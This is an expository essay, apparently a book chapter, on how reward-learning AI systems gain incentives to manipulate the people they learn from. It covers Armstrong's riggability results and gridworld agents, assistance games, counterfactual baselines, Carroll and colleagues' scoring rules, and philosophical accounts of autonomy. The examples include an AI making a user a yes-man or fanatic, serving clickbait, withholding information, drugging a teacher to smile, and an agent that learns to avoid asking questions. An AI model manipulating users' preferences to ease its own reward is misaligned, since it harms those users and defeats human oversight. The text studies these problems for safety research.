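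The sensitivity test uses a simple relabelling, adding 3 to Ada's coin score, but the theorem allows more drastic ones. With these, the engineers can check whether the AI accepted a loss that none of its candidate goals could justify, so they no longer need to judge whether Ada's final values differ between two runs. However, the theorem only guarantees that a revealing set of numbers exists. To construct it, the engineers would have to know where the AI's influence lies, which would make the test almost unnecessary.

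Ada's example involves a guaranteed loss even without relabelling. Making her a stamp fanatic and then supplying stamps scores 9 − 2 = 7 by the stamp function, while supplying the stamps without changing her would score 9. If unwanted supplies are worth nothing, the second plan also scores 2 higher by the garden and coin functions. Changing Ada is therefore wasted effort by the standard of every candidate goal, and the AI does it only to decide which goal counts.

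An honest question also takes effort, but it can be worth asking if either answer is possible, because the AI will act differently depending on the answer.

### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on the career example. The agent moves around a grid of twelve squares. From its starting square, the money is one square north, the stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and every move subtracts 0.1 under both. The first parent the agent visits determines the career. If it visits neither, each reward function gets half the weight.

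The agents learned by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used by the system that learned to polarise simulated users, with 1,000 training runs for each set-up. The experiments compared a standard agent with one that treated the career the mother would have named by default as the correct one, even if nobody asked her. "True" scores below are measured against the mother's answer, though the researchers could as easily have chosen the father's.

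| What the parents will say | What the standard agent learned to do | Score by its own process | True score | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Visit nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visit the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
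| They agree, either answer equally likely | Visit the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the mother always says "banker", so the agent has nothing to learn from asking her. It walks to her anyway, because the banker's reward function counts in full only once she has answered. The detour takes four extra moves and lowers the score under both reward functions, so it is the kind of certain loss described in the theorem.

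The agent's refusal to ask is more worrying. If it visited the father, he would say "doctor", and it would score 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the stethoscope. By visiting nobody, it keeps the banker's function at half weight and scores ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 for taking the money. This happens because the process defaults to 50–50 until somebody answers, even when the agent can predict the answer perfectly. A default that matched the agent's prediction would remove the reward for avoiding the question.

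In the third row, the process is unriggable, and the agent chooses the father only because he is closer. This does no harm when the parents agree, which happens half the time, and the agent then averages 5.2. When they disagree, it follows the wrong answer and gets −0.3, which brings the overall average to 2.45. A chatbot that relied on whichever reviewer answered fastest would have the same fault.

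All of these results could be calculated in advance, so they aren't evidence about how often real systems rig their learning. They do show that ordinary trial and error finds these strategies even when nothing in the agent represents a plan to deceive.

### Applying the conditions to Ada

Suppose Ada's AI will pursue whatever goal she agrees to at the end of the year. It expects to learn "garden" if it leaves her alone and "stamps" if it makes her a stamp fanatic. The learning process is riggable because the expected result depends on the AI's policy, even if the AI never rigs it.

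A yes-man makes the process more obviously riggable, because the AI learns from her whatever it has just proposed. The 2020 research mentions an algorithm that earned reward when a user entered a secret password correctly, so it had a motive to give the user the password while supposedly asking for it. A yes-man's agreement is about as uninformative as that user's answer, because the AI supplied both. This check catches the yes-man whom Armstrong's original test missed, because it compares what the AI would learn under different policies.

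If the AI has turned Ada into a yes-man, her answer still depends on what it proposes next, so an inspector can discover this at any time by having the AI propose something else. If the AI has made her a permanent stamp fanatic, nothing it does will alter her answer, and the process is unriggable from then on. An inspector who arrives after that has to consider what the AI could have done before she changed.

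The check would also miss a change that the AI can't avoid making. If every policy open to a recommender would leave Ada obsessed with stamps, the expected result would be the same for all of them. Switching the recommender off would make a difference, but the definition counts this only if doing nothing is one of the recommender's own options.

Honest teaching can fail the check too. If the AI can offer Ada a music course that would probably lead her to love jazz, what it expects to learn about her tastes depends on whether it makes the offer. The definition has no term for how the AI changed her, so it treats the course and the manipulation alike. Armstrong and colleagues accept that any process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable. Ruling out riggable processes would therefore rule out many of the ways people can correct an AI that has misunderstood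 them.

Engineers could try to make teaching pass the test by defining the target as what Ada would want after hearing a lot of jazz. The AI arguably doesn't control what that is, and the course is a way of discovering it. But the AI also doesn't control what Ada would want after a year of flattery and lies. Somebody has to decide which of these should count, because the formulas don't determine it.

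An AI can also pass the check without protecting Ada at all. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagined an AI that is certain its reward function is the amount its human teacher smiles. Nothing the AI does can change which reward function it has, so its learning is uninfluenceable, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Similarly, a company could give its AI the single fixed goal of winning Ada's approval. The AI would have nothing left to learn about its goal and a strong incentive to make her a yes-man. The commenter suggested that a useful condition would have to treat the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the AI's environment.

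### Would a well-designed assistant rig its learning?

One proposed solution is the *assistance game*, which earlier work called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It formalizes Russell's proposal for machines that start uncertain about what people want. A person and an AI assistant share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that this design removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the person's true goal and not on their feedback. They trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. In tests with a simulated player, the assistant cut the building actions the player needed from about 200 to 158. It also reduced the work of real players.

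Alignment researcher Rohin Shah gave the theoretical argument in a discussion under Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* (2020). He accepted that rigging is optimal for a system in two parts, where an estimator infers the person's reward function by a fixed rule and an actor maximises the inferred function. The actor can have information about the world that the estimator lacks, and can use it to skew the estimate. But in an assistance game, one system does both jobs, and it maximises expected reward under its prior. The true reward function doesn't change during the game, so the assistant can't expect to push its own beliefs in a chosen direction.

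A yes-man would be useless to such an assistant, as Ada's example illustrates. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that she wants stamps, worth 9, and a 90% chance that she wants a garden, worth 5. If it acts now, it should choose the garden, for an average of 4.5. If it first asks an honest question that she answers correctly nine times out of ten, a "stamps" answer raises the probability of stamps to 50%, and a "garden" answer lowers it to about 1%. Acting on her answer brings the average to 4.86. If it makes her a yes-man instead, she will say "stamps" whatever she originally wanted, so the probability stays at 10%. The garden is still the best choice, but the assistant loses 1 point by manipulating her, which lowers the average to 3.5.

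The assistant might wrongly believe that a "yes" always reflects what someone wanted all along. It could then learn the wrong thing from Ada, but it would see no advantage in trying to produce a false "yes", because it would believe that was impossible.

Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020) that the assumptions connecting behaviour to preferences are harder to get right than the prior. Someone who keeps returning to a restaurant and praising its hot pot probably likes hot pot, but they might be doing it because they owe money to the mobster who owns the place. Assistance games typically assume that people know their own reward function and choose better options more often than worse ones, but Armstrong thinks both assumptions are false.

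His main example is heroin. Suppose the AI works out that a person would refuse heroin if asked today, but would ask for more after being forced to take it. If the person knows their own reward function and is roughly rational, the AI needs a reward function that explains both responses. One that fits is "heroin is bad if you ask me first and good if you force it on me first". An AI that believed this would force heroin on the person without asking. Its estimator and actor would know the same facts and agree on the plan, so neither would be tricking the other.

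People have many ordinary preferences that are conditional in this way, so a sensible prior should not exclude such a reward function as absurd. They want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. A patient may want an operation only if they consent to it, which gives the AI a reason to persuade them to consent. Armstrong therefore argues that calling the reward function "fixed" rules out very little, because a fixed function can depend on conditions that the AI can change.

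He also compares the heroin with strawberries. Someone feels sick at the thought of strawberries, but would come to love them after a few tries. Most people would let an AI argue mildly for trying one, but nobody would let it force heroin on someone. As with Bob and Diana, the change in tastes alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the AI's assumptions must include our judgements about acceptable influence. Armstrong thinks an assistance game is slightly safer than learning from behaviour alone, because the person can say "don't give me heroin". But an AI that could already predict what the person would say in any situation would gain little from hearing it.

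Shah and Armstrong disagreed less than it first seemed. Shah said he had meant only that an optimal assistant won't rig its learning relative to its own prior. He agreed that a bad prior leads to bad behaviour, and that assistance games "don't even come close to addressing" the challenge of people who learn new preferences. Armstrong said he had misunderstood the point, and agreed that there is no rigging if the prior is about things truly beyond the AI's influence. He added that many set-ups only appear to meet this condition. For example, an AI that starts at 50–50 between cake and death and then believes the programmer appears to have a prior with an update rule, but it can rig the result by influencing the programmer.

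Shah's argument is sound, but it assumes that the person can't change, and fanatics and yes-men are people who have changed. Later theory has relaxed this assumption only in part. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues let the person's preferences differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant can't affect it. They also prove fundamental limits on learning optimal assistance in an adaptive setting, where the sequence isn't fixed in advance.

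Accounting for the AI's influence on a person again raises the question of whose preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget this and order fast food. A designer could write one large reward function that covers Alice in both states of mind, just as one function covers Armstrong's person when hungry and when full. But the designer would still have to decide which request the function should favour, and an assistant that could soothe Alice's worries about her health could change which request she made.

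Even with fixed goals and a sound prior, an assistant may have reasons to mislead the person it serves. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between two computers for a job. Both are built for ordinary processing, but the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine to find out which kind the person prefers. It then uses the answer in later decisions. The learning is uninfluenceable, because the preference existed before the trick, and the assistant's only purpose in learning the preference is to help.

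The incentive for this trick disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they prefer. But the assistant can still have an incentive to withhold information, even if neither knows anything the other doesn't. Suppose a person makes more mistakes when two options are close in value. One of two settings for a program is worth nothing, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal chances. A full manual reveals the exact value, while a short summary reveals only which setting is better, so the better one looks worth 4. Under the standard model of such mistakes, which the paper uses, the person gets an average value of about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. An assistant that optimizes only for the person's results would therefore withhold the manual.

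## Comparing the person with who they would have been without the AI

An AI gains from changing Ada mainly because its score depends on what she wants afterwards. Engineers could instead score it by what she would have wanted if it had never acted. Armstrong mentioned this remedy in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, the post where he described fanatics and yes-men, but he moved on to the sensitivity test because he thought it was unclear how to define these hypothetical preferences. He published a formal version of the remedy the same day.

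### The reward function in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the remedy with an envelope that contains the AI's reward function. If engineers tell the AI to maximise the function put in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what that function is. If they tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write an easy function itself, or talk the writer into one. The remedy is to tell it to maximise the function that the writer would have put there in an hour if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still forge a note or flatter the writer, but neither changes what the writer would have written in its absence. The real note is useful to the AI only as evidence of what that would have been, and tampering would make the evidence less reliable.

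Suppose Ada would have wanted her garden at the end of the year if her AI had stayed off. If the AI leaves her alone and provides the garden, it scores 5. If it makes her a stamp fanatic and provides stamps, it gets nothing for the stamps and loses 2 for the effort of changing her. Even after changing her, its best plan is to provide the garden, which scores 3 if she is a fanatic and 4 if she is a yes-man, so changing her only lowers its score.

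The same construction works for any reward-learning process. Engineers choose a default policy, such as doing nothing. For every possible world, they work out which histories that policy could produce and what the process would learn from each, and then average the results. In the symbols used earlier, with π now standing for the default policy:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ), added up over every h

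The AI's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side. The correct reward function depends only on the world μ, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

The comparison agent in the gridworld experiments worked this way, with walking to the mother as its default policy. Doing nothing would have been a poor default there. Each career would have kept half the weight in every possible world, so the agent would always have taken the money, even if both parents wanted a doctor.

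An AI that learns by asking therefore needs a default in which somebody asks. Armstrong suggested a policy of pure learning as the default instead of doing nothing, but warned that a badly defined one could create bad incentives. If Ada's answer depends on which hobby someone asks her about, the engineers' choice of questions also helps determine what the AI will pursue.

### Why such preferences are hard to define

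Armstrong's post gives no reasons for his doubt, but writing the instruction down raises several problems. It refers to a world that doesn't exist, so somebody has to describe that world. If the AI had failed to switch on, the writer would have noticed, and might have put a complaint to the manufacturer in the envelope instead of a reward function. Engineers could specify a world in which nobody expected the AI, but then nobody would have been writing a reward function for it. Armstrong and his co-authors add that even an instruction to ask a parent requires definitions of "asking" and "parent" that a machine can apply.

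There may also be no single answer to what Ada would have wanted. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* argues that accidents such as mood and group loyalty determine many of people's views, and that a politician can change the opinions of many voters with one statement. Suppose chance events would have left Ada wanting her garden 60% of the time and stamps 40%. Under the formula, the AI then maximises a mixture of the two. If it can provide only one, the garden is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3 and stamps are worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, so it gives stamps to a woman who would probably have wanted a garden. It has no reason to manipulate her, but it still favours whichever preference is easiest to satisfy.

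People will also face questions they haven't considered yet. Without the AI, Ada would never have had to decide how much of her life to hand over to it, so her counterfactual self may have no opinion on that. Armstrong concludes that somebody will have to choose how to settle such questions, and that the choice can't be free of values. For example, he answers "do you want it to?" to the question of whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals what they really want.

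### Influence as a departure from the baseline

In their 2024 model, Carroll and colleagues already define influence by a similar comparison, with a person whose AI always does nothing. Formally, this no-AI baseline is the *natural reward evolution*, the probability distribution over all the sequences of cognitive states that person might pass through.

The definition compares probabilities, not individual lives. If Ada had a 10% chance of taking up stamps without the AI and the AI raises it to 30%, the AI has influenced her, even if she stays with her garden. A stricter definition covers incentives to influence someone towards a particular result. Such an incentive exists if that result is the most likely one at the end under every optimal policy, but not under inaction. Ada's AI would not meet this definition by raising the chance of stamps to 30% if she remained more likely to keep her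 garden.

Some systems, such as recommenders, have no obvious way of doing nothing, because they always have to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, because they expect a site that ranks items by users' votes to do this by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Scoring rules that limit influence

The model also includes a comparison of several scoring rules that might prevent unwanted influence. Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate living as one, is a hard case for most of them.

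*Natural-shifts reward* scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step without the AI, weighted by how likely each set of preferences was. The AI gains nothing from turning Bob into a believer, because he would have remained a sceptic without it. The rule also avoids some of the lock-in that scoring by initial preferences causes, since the preferences used for scoring change whenever Bob would have changed his mind anyway.

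But the rule doesn't protect Derek. Without the AI, he would never act on his ambition, so he would never lose it. The preferences he would have had therefore rank a poet's life highest at every step, and the AI makes him a poet, as it does under initial scoring. The rule doesn't protect the reader of clickbait either, for a similar reason. Without clickbait, she would never have become disillusioned, so her disillusionment doesn't affect the score, and the AI can keep showing her misleading headlines.

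*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tested a related approach that aims to give the AI no reason to change a "delicate" part of the world, such as a person's preferences. In a simple environment, the agent passed up chances to change that part but still responded when something else changed it. In a simulated content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, the approach removed the incentive to manipulate users' preferences. The same experiment showed that removing the incentive doesn't guarantee safety in an unstable environment, because the AI can still disturb people's preferences without having a reason to.

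Under *constrained real-time reward*, the AI maximises the person's score at each moment, but it may use only policies that leave their preferences developing exactly as they would have without it. This protects both Bob and Derek, but it also rules out almost anything useful. For example, the AI couldn't give Ada a good recipe if it would make her slightly fonder of soup.

*Myopic reward* needs no baseline. It is real-time scoring with a planning horizon of one step. Under it, the AI leaves the sceptical Bob alone but serves clickbait. If Bob becomes a believer in some other way, the AI shows him videos from then on. The AI also pushes Derek into poetry, because that step scores highest when judged by his ambition.

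*Privileged reward* scores everything by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct. Unlike the natural-shifts rule, it can allow the AI to help someone become wiser than they would have been unaided, but somebody has to choose the preferences. Carroll and colleagues connect the rule with two older ideas: the philosophers' ideal observer, who is fully informed, impartial and calm, and Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can reach either state, so there is no such person to ask for feedback. A sensible choice of preferences can also have bad results, since privileging Derek's ambition again makes him a miserable poet.

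The table gives the best plan under each rule, with real-time scoring for comparison. Bob starts as a sceptic, and the privileged preferences are the ones each person starts with.

| Rule | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News until the last step |
| Natural-shifts | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
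| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait until she is disillusioned |
| Privileged | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait |
| Every version must agree | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

It isn't obvious that an AI should leave Derek alone. He wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, and a good friend might encourage him to try and then let him stop. None of the rules in the table selects that plan. Final scoring comes closest, but for a bad reason. It keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, because stopping restores his old ambition and makes him approve of the years he hated.

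### Requiring every version of the person to agree

The last rule in the table, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A plan is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would score it at least as high as inaction. Among these plans, the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other plan would get a higher score from one version without getting a lower score from another.

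A commenter on *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* recalled a legend with the same logic. The ancient Sumerians supposedly reconsidered their sober decisions while drunk and their drunken decisions while sober, and acted only on those they accepted in both states.

The rule has two advantages. It never adds one version's score to another's, so it doesn't need a common scale for the old Bob and the new one. It also allows some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three think staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore allows the AI to persuade Taylor, but doesn't determine which career it should recommend.

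It is also stricter than asking people afterwards whether they are glad. The philosopher Laurie Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person later judges that it left them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and suggested that the person should approve both before and after. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long plans and to versions of the person who never exist.

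Those extra versions make the rule very cautious. Suppose the AI could turn Ada into someone who thinks gardens are wicked. The AI doesn't intend to do this, but that version of Ada can still veto planting roses because she would rather the AI did nothing. The more kinds of person an AI can create, the more vetoes it faces, so a more powerful AI may have fewer permitted ways to help.

ParetoUD selects inaction in four of the paper's five worked examples, and the constrained rule selects it in all five. Both rules leave Diana tired on the couch. Carroll and colleagues built these examples to bring a person's different selves into conflict, not to represent what assistants usually do. The examples therefore show that the rules can forbid nearly everything, but not that they usually would. The researchers suggest that designers should ask whether to build the system at all if inaction is the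 only permitted plan.

The remaining example shows that unanimity can also permit too much. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his aim to three, so he drinks two. His own score then falls from −1 to −5, because he is anxious and continues to miss his target. ParetoUD still selects this plan. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, and each version's anxiety is the same whichever plan it is judging, so none of them counts the anxiety against the plan. The paper marks the result as hard to assess. A rule that also considered how Charlie felt about becoming more anxious might well reject the plan, but the model has no direct way to represent preferences about being changed.

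### Predicting what people would have wanted

All of the rules that use a baseline need an estimate of it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed learning one from records of what users saw and chose. The method has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict each user's next choice from their history. The model must first estimate the user's current preferences, and a fixed assumption about how preferences lead to choices then turns that estimate into a prediction.
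2. Simulate a new recommender. The model guesses what the user would choose from its first list, adds that choice to the history, updates the estimated preferences and repeats.
3. Do the same for a baseline recommender, and compare the two sets of preferences.

The ideal baseline is how someone's preferences would develop if they could see and consider everything available. Nobody has data on such a person, so the method instead uses a recommender that picks items at random. It then measures how much less a user would have valued the items they chose if their preferences had developed under random recommendations.

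The method was tested on simulated users whose preferences could move around a circle. At two points on the circle, users chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged in three ways. The penalised recommender earned its reward equally from all three totals.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
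|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender best satisfied the preferences its users had at the time, but their former selves would have found their new choices worthless. The penalty mostly prevented this, but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company would notice it.

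These figures depend on perfect knowledge of how users' preferences change. Carroll and colleagues also trained and evaluated recommenders inside the learned model. For the penalised recommender, the model estimated a combined score of 15.15, close to the true 15.52. For the unpenalised one, it estimated 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. The model still ranked them correctly, so it could help an engineer choose between two recommenders. It would be less safe for deciding whether a single recommender is acceptable, because it greatly overestimated the manipulative one's score.

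Even the random recommender wasn't neutral, because the simulation assumes that people adapt their tastes to what they expect to find. Users drifted towards the easy point opposite the one the trained recommenders led them to. Real users would be more complicated, and researchers can't look up their true preferences to check the estimates.

### Withholding access and recording values

A company could avoid much of this modelling by giving its AI to a random half of the people who sign up and making the others wait. Suppose that after a year 300 of the 1,000 people with the AI want to collect stamps, compared with 100 of the 1,000 without it. Chance aside, the AI raised the rate by 20 percentage points. If it never turned anyone away from stamps, about 200 of the 300 want to collect them because of the AI, but the company can't tell which 200. It could still apply the natural-shifts rule,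 which uses only probabilities, but it couldn't tell Ada whether her own love of stamps came from the AI.

The company also has to decide what the others get while they wait. Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content face the same choice, according to the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues. They most often compare an algorithm with a feed in reverse chronological order, but some compare it with another recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all. Comparing it with a chronological feed isolates the effect of the ranking, while comparing it with no platform also includes the effect of reading the posts. A site could therefore look harmful compared with no platform even if its ranking looks harmless compared with a chronological feed.

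Taking an AI away from people who already use it is a weaker test. If Ada loses her assistant after two years, she doesn't become the person she would have been without it. She may keep the new preferences, or she may just miss the assistant.

Values recorded in advance give a more personal baseline than a comparison group does. Ada could write down what she cares about before she first uses the AI, and engineers could store the record where the AI can't alter it. Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a very crude baseline, because any change then looks suspicious, even the changes everyone goes through. Recording the comparison group's values too helps with this. If people without the AI move away from their recorded values as far and in the same directions as people with it, ordinary life probably explains the change.

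Ada could also record which kinds of influence she would accept. She would probably allow a pleasant conversation with someone who disagrees with her, but this permission would also cover the ten-minute brainwashing that Armstrong imagined. He points out that it is hard to tell how much people's approval of conversation depends on their beliefs about what it can do.

### When the baseline misleads

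If nearly everyone already uses AI, a comparison group without it is hard to find, and the results are hard to interpret. People who avoid AI by choice probably differ from those who use it. If a company withholds its AI from randomly chosen people, they still talk to friends who use it and read what it wrote, so their preferences shift too and the measured effect shrinks. Researchers could compare one assistant with another, but this would measure only the differences between them. If every assistant encouraged stamp collecting equally, the comparison would find no influence.

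The definition of influence similarly misses cases where either of two AIs would have been enough to change a person. Suppose Ada uses two assistants, and either could make her a stamp fanatic on its own. If engineers imagine switching off one, the other still converts her, so by that comparison neither influenced her, although together they did. Engineers would have to imagine switching off both, and with thousands of systems in use, they would have to imagine a society that no longer exists. Records from before the systems spread could help, but engineers could learn little from them about how people's values would have developed since.

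The baseline can also be worse than what the AI would do. Elsa might have joined the cult that venerates jazz even without an AI. The natural-shifts rule would then score her assistant by the values the cult gave her. The constrained rule would forbid the assistant to answer her questions about the cult honestly if the answers might change her mind. ParetoUD would give the devoted Elsa a veto. State propaganda could do the same to a whole population, and an AI that left everyone's beliefs as the propaganda made them would count as having no influence. Engineers could replace the baseline with what Elsa would have wanted without the cult, but they would then be deciding which influences on her were acceptable, as they do under privileged reward.

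Real learning causes the opposite error. People use a tutor or a therapy chatbot because they want it to change them, so a successful one will always move them away from the baseline. If a pupil would have kept hating mathematics without the tutor, the natural-shifts rule scores every lesson by the preferences of someone who hates mathematics.

A better comparison would give the comparison group the same information without the AI. Suppose Ada's assistant tells its users about the history of stamps, and the comparison group reads the same facts in a leaflet. If both groups become equally interested, the facts probably account for the change. If the assistant's users become far more interested, the way it presented the facts made the difference. It may have explained them well or waited until people were lonely to bring them up, and investigators would have to read the conversations to find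 out which.

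## When the manipulated person approves of the change

Suppose investigators read the conversations and find that Ada's assistant waited until she was lonely before it mentioned stamps. When they tell her, she may reply that she has never been happier and that they should leave her collection alone. Her reply suggests an argument that the assistant did her no wrong:

1. A person's values are the ones they endorse, meaning that they approve of them on reflection.
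2. The changed person endorses the new values.
3. To serve a person is to satisfy the values they have.
4. So an AI that changes someone's values and then satisfies the new ones has served that person.

Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any future orders for unhealthy food, could end up in the same position. Carroll and colleagues imagine that the assistant soothes her worries about her health until she eats fast food without guilt. She would be truly satisfied and would endorse the assistant's influence, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

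We can't reject the argument by saying Ada's new values don't count. If outsiders could dismiss her sincere values because they disliked how she came by them, they could do the same to anyone with an unusual religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy, the capacity to live by motives that are one's own, as a barrier to unchecked paternalism. Whether autonomy protects Ada's stamp collecting depends on whether her desire to collect stamps is her own.

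### Wanting the desires one has

The best-known account of what makes a desire one's own, by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, relies on meta-preferences. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want that craving not to move him to act. Frankfurt calls a wish about which desires move one to act a *second-order volition*. If the smoker lights up anyway, he acts on a desire that isn't fully his own, because he doesn't want it to move him.

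Some manipulation is wrong on this view. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses the philosopher Alfred Mele's example of Carl, who has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. A manipulator gives him one extra, resistible urge to snack each day, and he gives in about 5% of the time, which comes to about nine snacks over the six months. Carl doesn't want these urges to move him, so on Frankfurt's view, satisfying them doesn't serve him. The same applies to a recommender that keeps people watching when they wish they could stop.

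A stamp fanatic is more like an addict who is glad to be addicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) calls accounts *coherentist* if they say that people govern themselves when their motives agree with their own point of view. On a strict account of this kind, the contented addict is autonomous even if he couldn't resist the drug. But Frankfurt himself thought that the contented addict takes the drug freely but lacks free will, because he would take it whether or not he approved. Likewise, if Ada would go on collecting stamps even after she came to regret it, her approval just happens to match what she would do anyway.

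### Installing the approval too

A manipulator can also produce the person's approval of the change. *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (Matheson, 2018) discusses the case of Beth, a talented philosopher who works only as much as she must because she enjoys other things more. Her dean has scientists find out what makes her colleague Ann so industrious, copy Ann's values into Beth and erase the competing ones. On critical reflection, Beth now fully supports her way of life, just as Ann does. She meets Frankfurt's conditions, although her devotion to work seems to be the dean's doing and not hers.

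Asking whether Beth also approves of her approval doesn't help, because the scientists could have installed that too. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that moving up to higher levels of desire can never guarantee that a choice is autonomous. Frankfurt also requires people to identify with their desires wholeheartedly, but a fanatic would meet that requirement, while someone torn between her garden and her stamps might not. It also isn't enough for all of a person's values to fit together, because manipulation could make even a whole life coherent, as Christman (1991) points out in *Autonomy and Personal History*.

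Frankfurt accepted this consequence of his view. De Marco and Cyr report in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that he thought how freely someone acts doesn't depend on how the conditions that lead them to choose came about. They describe another case of Mele's that makes this hard to believe. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists replace her values with a killer's while she sleeps. She wakes with her memory intact and is surprised to want to kill her neighbour. She reflects, finds that the desire fits her new values perfectly, and kills him. Many people judge that she isn't responsible for killing him.

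In a variant, an electromagnetic storm changes a woman called Natalie in the same way. If her new values aren't her own either, people can lose their own values without anyone intending it, which matters for AI systems that change people unintentionally.

These examples were built to test ideas about blame, and whether Ada deserves credit for her stamps doesn't matter here. A person might be blameless for acting on new values and still benefit from having them satisfied. But according to De Marco and Cyr, one explanation of our reaction to Sally is that we notice her lost autonomy and mistake it for a lack of responsibility. If so, the examples bear directly on Ada. Our reaction doesn't seem to depend on the killing either. When the psychologists instead give a killer Sally's kind values, many people would give him no credit for his later charitable deeds.

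### Where the value came from

*Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) describes "psychological twins", two people with exactly the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, and brainwashers implanted them in the other against her will. If only the first twin holds her values autonomously, the difference must lie in the past, because the twins are now psychologically identical. Theories on which autonomy depends partly on a person's past are called *historical*.

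Christman proposed one in 1991. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which in simpler words are:

- The person didn't resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention.
- The lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- The reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

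Ada's love of stamps fails the first condition if she would have objected to the assistant's timing had she noticed it. The yes-man probably fails the second condition. She let her deference grow because the AI had already worn down her trust in her own judgement.

Christman lets the person judge, as far as possible, whether the way she was changed is acceptable. He argues that for any strange way of forming choices, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. If Ada had always liked the idea of an assistant that secretly picked her next passion, she might have no complaint.

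But the account relies on what Ada would have done, which can be hard to establish. Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, admits that irrelevant accidents could affect the answer. For example, whether Ada objected or laughed might have depended on her mood that day. He also notes that someone can love playing the piano and hate how their teacher taught them. Similarly, Ada could resent what the assistant did and still love her stamps.

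Mele objects that a good origin isn't enough to make a desire autonomous. He imagines an addiction specialist who makes herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of the desire. It is no longer autonomous, even though she developed it autonomously. Mele therefore also requires that the person either can shed the desire or doesn't rationally judge it best to do so. The specialist fails this requirement, but the fanatic meets it because she never judges it best to give up stamps.

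Mele's later theory, which Weimer describes, is better at identifying the fanatic. Under this theory, a value isn't authentic if it arose by bypassing the person's capacities for controlling their mental life, this left them practically unable to shed it, and certain further conditions hold. "Practically unable" means their own psychology prevents them from bringing about whatever would free them. Brain surgery that gave Ada a permanent passion for stamps would clearly fit this description, but a year of well-timed stories might not, because she could have stopped to think about each one.

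The yes-man can give up stamps as soon as the AI proposes coins, but she can't give up her deference to the AI. The theory therefore applies to her only if we examine that deference.

### The problem of upbringing

Parents shape a child's values long before the child can judge what they are doing. A historical account of autonomy that rejected every value with such an origin would imply that nobody has values of their own. *Autonomy, ethical* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this result by requiring only that people can assess their values critically, not that they created them from nothing. On this view, a child raised in a religion can be autonomous if she grows up able to question it. If her education removed this ability, her teachers would remain in control of her.

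This answer makes a value's origin less important than the person's current abilities. That brings back the problem of the twins, who have the same abilities.

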